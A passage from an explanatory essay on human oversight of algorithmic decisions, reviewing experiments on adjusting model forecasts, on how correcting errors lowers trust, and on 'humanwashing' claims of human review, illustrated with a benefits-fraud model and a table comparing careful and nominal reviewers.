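A likely reason is that participants had the same facts as the model. The model is far off when a student does much better or worse than those facts suggest, and participants couldn't tell when this would happen either. They also never found out which predictions had been wrong, so they couldn't learn from experience. An officer who can phone a claimant is in a better position because they can get facts the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to forecasts reduced errors, but small ones didn't help. People may do better when they change a forecast because of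 something they know than when they just feel they should change it.

The right to adjust a model's predictions improved performance in one experiment but not the other because participants had different alternatives to the model. For Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, the alternative was their own guesswork, which was much worse, so persuading them to use the model was a big improvement, even if their adjustments then made the predictions slightly worse. Sele and Chugunova's participants could turn down the model and still get an equally good prediction from someone else, so persuading them to choose the model gained nothing, and their adjustments made the results worse.

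Suppose, using round numbers close to those in the studies, that the model alone is off by 18 ranks, the model with people's adjustments by 18.6 and people alone by 24. If 32% of people use a fixed model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is about 22.1 ranks. If 76% use an adjustable model, it falls to about 19.9. But if everybody has to use the model, the fixed version is more accurate, with an error of 18 ranks compared with 18.6.

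The case for giving operators control to win their trust therefore depends on whether they can refuse to use the system. A doctor who can ignore a diagnostic tool may need to feel some control before she will use it. A benefits agency can order its officers to use the fraud model, so it gains less from winning their trust and should ask whether their changes improve the results. Officers who resent the order may still find ways around it, like the Polish clerks who could enter different answers to get a different profile. Where some control is necessary, limiting the size of each adjustment is an easy way to reduce the damage from bad ones, but it would also stop an officer from rejecting a fraud accusation after learning that the claimant was in hospital.

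Sele and Chugunova's participants were mostly students, and the loss of accuracy was small, at 0.6 ranks. The participants' views on oversight were much like the public's, even though most were at technical universities and liked algorithms. When asked whether a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They may not have realised that people like themselves had just made the predictions worse, or they may have thought that oversight was worth some loss of accuracy.

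### Correcting a machine and trusting it less

Adjusting a forecast is different from repairing obvious mistakes. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 people review 90 photographs in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around human faces. Some participants corrected the boxes and believed the system was learning from their corrections. The others only marked each picture right or wrong.

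In reality, the researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and decided in advance whether accuracy would rise from 70% to 90%, fall from 90% to 70% or stay at 80%. People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who only judged them, whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation between participants.

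Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. Participants can accept correct boxes on a picture at a glance but have to delete and redraw wrong ones, so they spend more of the session on the mistakes. If that is right, officers who correct the fraud model's errors all day may come to underestimate it, while a manager who sees only the finished decisions may overestimate it.

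In the 2020 experiment, only the people who corrected boxes believed that the system was learning, so either the correcting or the belief could have affected the results. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested these separately and kept the system's accuracy at 80% throughout. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference.

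The effect of correcting was weaker this time. With 107 participants, the difference in trust was not statistically significant, and the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (*p* = 0.050). The only clear result was that people who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse over the session. The paper's abstract still concludes that correcting errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. The 2020 study supports this, but the new experiment adds little, especially since it reuses the earlier data for two of its four groups.

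Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 participants, used a text classifier that sorted passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that mattered most to its choice. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the topic, and some also changed the list of words. Which words matter most is partly a matter of opinion, so changing them may feel more like teaching the system than correcting its mistakes. Neither kind of feedback significantly affected trust or perceived accuracy.

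That fits the idea that people lose trust when they correct objective errors but not when they give their opinion. However, no single experiment varied subjectivity. The text tasks also took longer and included a kind of explanation, and their topics had objectively right answers. The samples could also have been too small to detect a small effect.

Regardless of feedback, participants in the picture task tended to think the system was getting worse, and those in the text tasks tended to think it was getting better, although its accuracy never changed. In the text tasks, the highlighted words may have made the classifier's reasoning seem more sensible as people got used to it. If people's trust drifts like this within 25 minutes, an officer's growing confidence in a model over several months is weak evidence that the confidence is justified. The same goes for the Claude Code users who let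 the agent run with fewer approvals as they gained experience.

These experiments conflict less with those of Dietvorst and colleagues than they seem to. Participants in the forecasting studies could choose whether to change predictions and usually couldn't see whether the model was wrong, whereas those in the picture task had to fix every error, and the errors were obvious. An agency that wants officers to feel in control should probably let them shape how the model handles a type of case, not just fix its individual mistakes. It would still need to tell them how accurate the model is, because people don't seem to learn this reliably from either kind of involvement.

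### Trust that a system doesn't deserve

If merely promising human review raises trust, a company can gain that trust without making the review useful. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call this *Humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how well they treat the environment. They argue that people use "human in the loop" to suggest that a system is safe without explaining what the human does or whether it helps.

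Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop". In a control loop, such as the one between a remote operator and a robot, the operator gets information back and can adjust the next instruction. A benefits officer who approves an accusation usually gets nothing back, so there is no loop in that sense. They accept the word for training, where a person's corrections return to the model.

Changing the word would probably not help much, since a company could mislead people just as easily with "human oversight". The paper also has no data on how often companies exaggerate or how many people they deceive. But the experiments above suggest the tactic could work. Job seekers gave almost full credit to a human who never saw the rejected applications, and Sele and Chugunova's participants felt more confident in results they had made worse.

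Wilson and colleagues recommend asking who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether it makes any difference. The last question is the most important for calibrated trust. Suppose the fraud model flags 1,000 claimants and 100 of them are innocent, so that without review an accused claimant has a 10% chance of being innocent. The table shows how much two reviewers would each change that chance. With either reviewer, the agency could say that an officer had checked every accusation.

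| | Careful reviewer | Nominal reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people cleared | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Guilty people cleared | 27 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Accusations that go out | 933 | 995 |
| Share of accusations that are wrong | 6.4% | 9.5% |

Learning that a careful reviewer checked an accusation should make people noticeably more confident in it, while learning that a nominal reviewer did should make almost no difference. Claimants can't tell which kind the agency employs unless it publishes how many planted errors its reviewers catch and how often their overrides prove correct when the cases are reinvestigated. An outside auditor would have to confirm the figures, because an agency that exaggerates its review could also exaggerate the numbers. The agency would also need to break them down by groups such as the self-employed, since a good average can hide a type of case in which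 the reviewers catch almost nothing.

Officers need the same breakdown by group for the model itself, and they should hear when an appeal overturns one of their decisions.

Accuracy figures won't satisfy people who want a human involved because they think an accusation should come from someone who has listened to them. As Wang and colleagues point out, a nominal reviewer gives applicants nothing they can invoke. The agency could give claimants the right to speak to the officer before the accusation takes effect, and give the officer the time and authority to drop it. A claimant who used that right would no longer have to take the agency's word that a person had considered her case.
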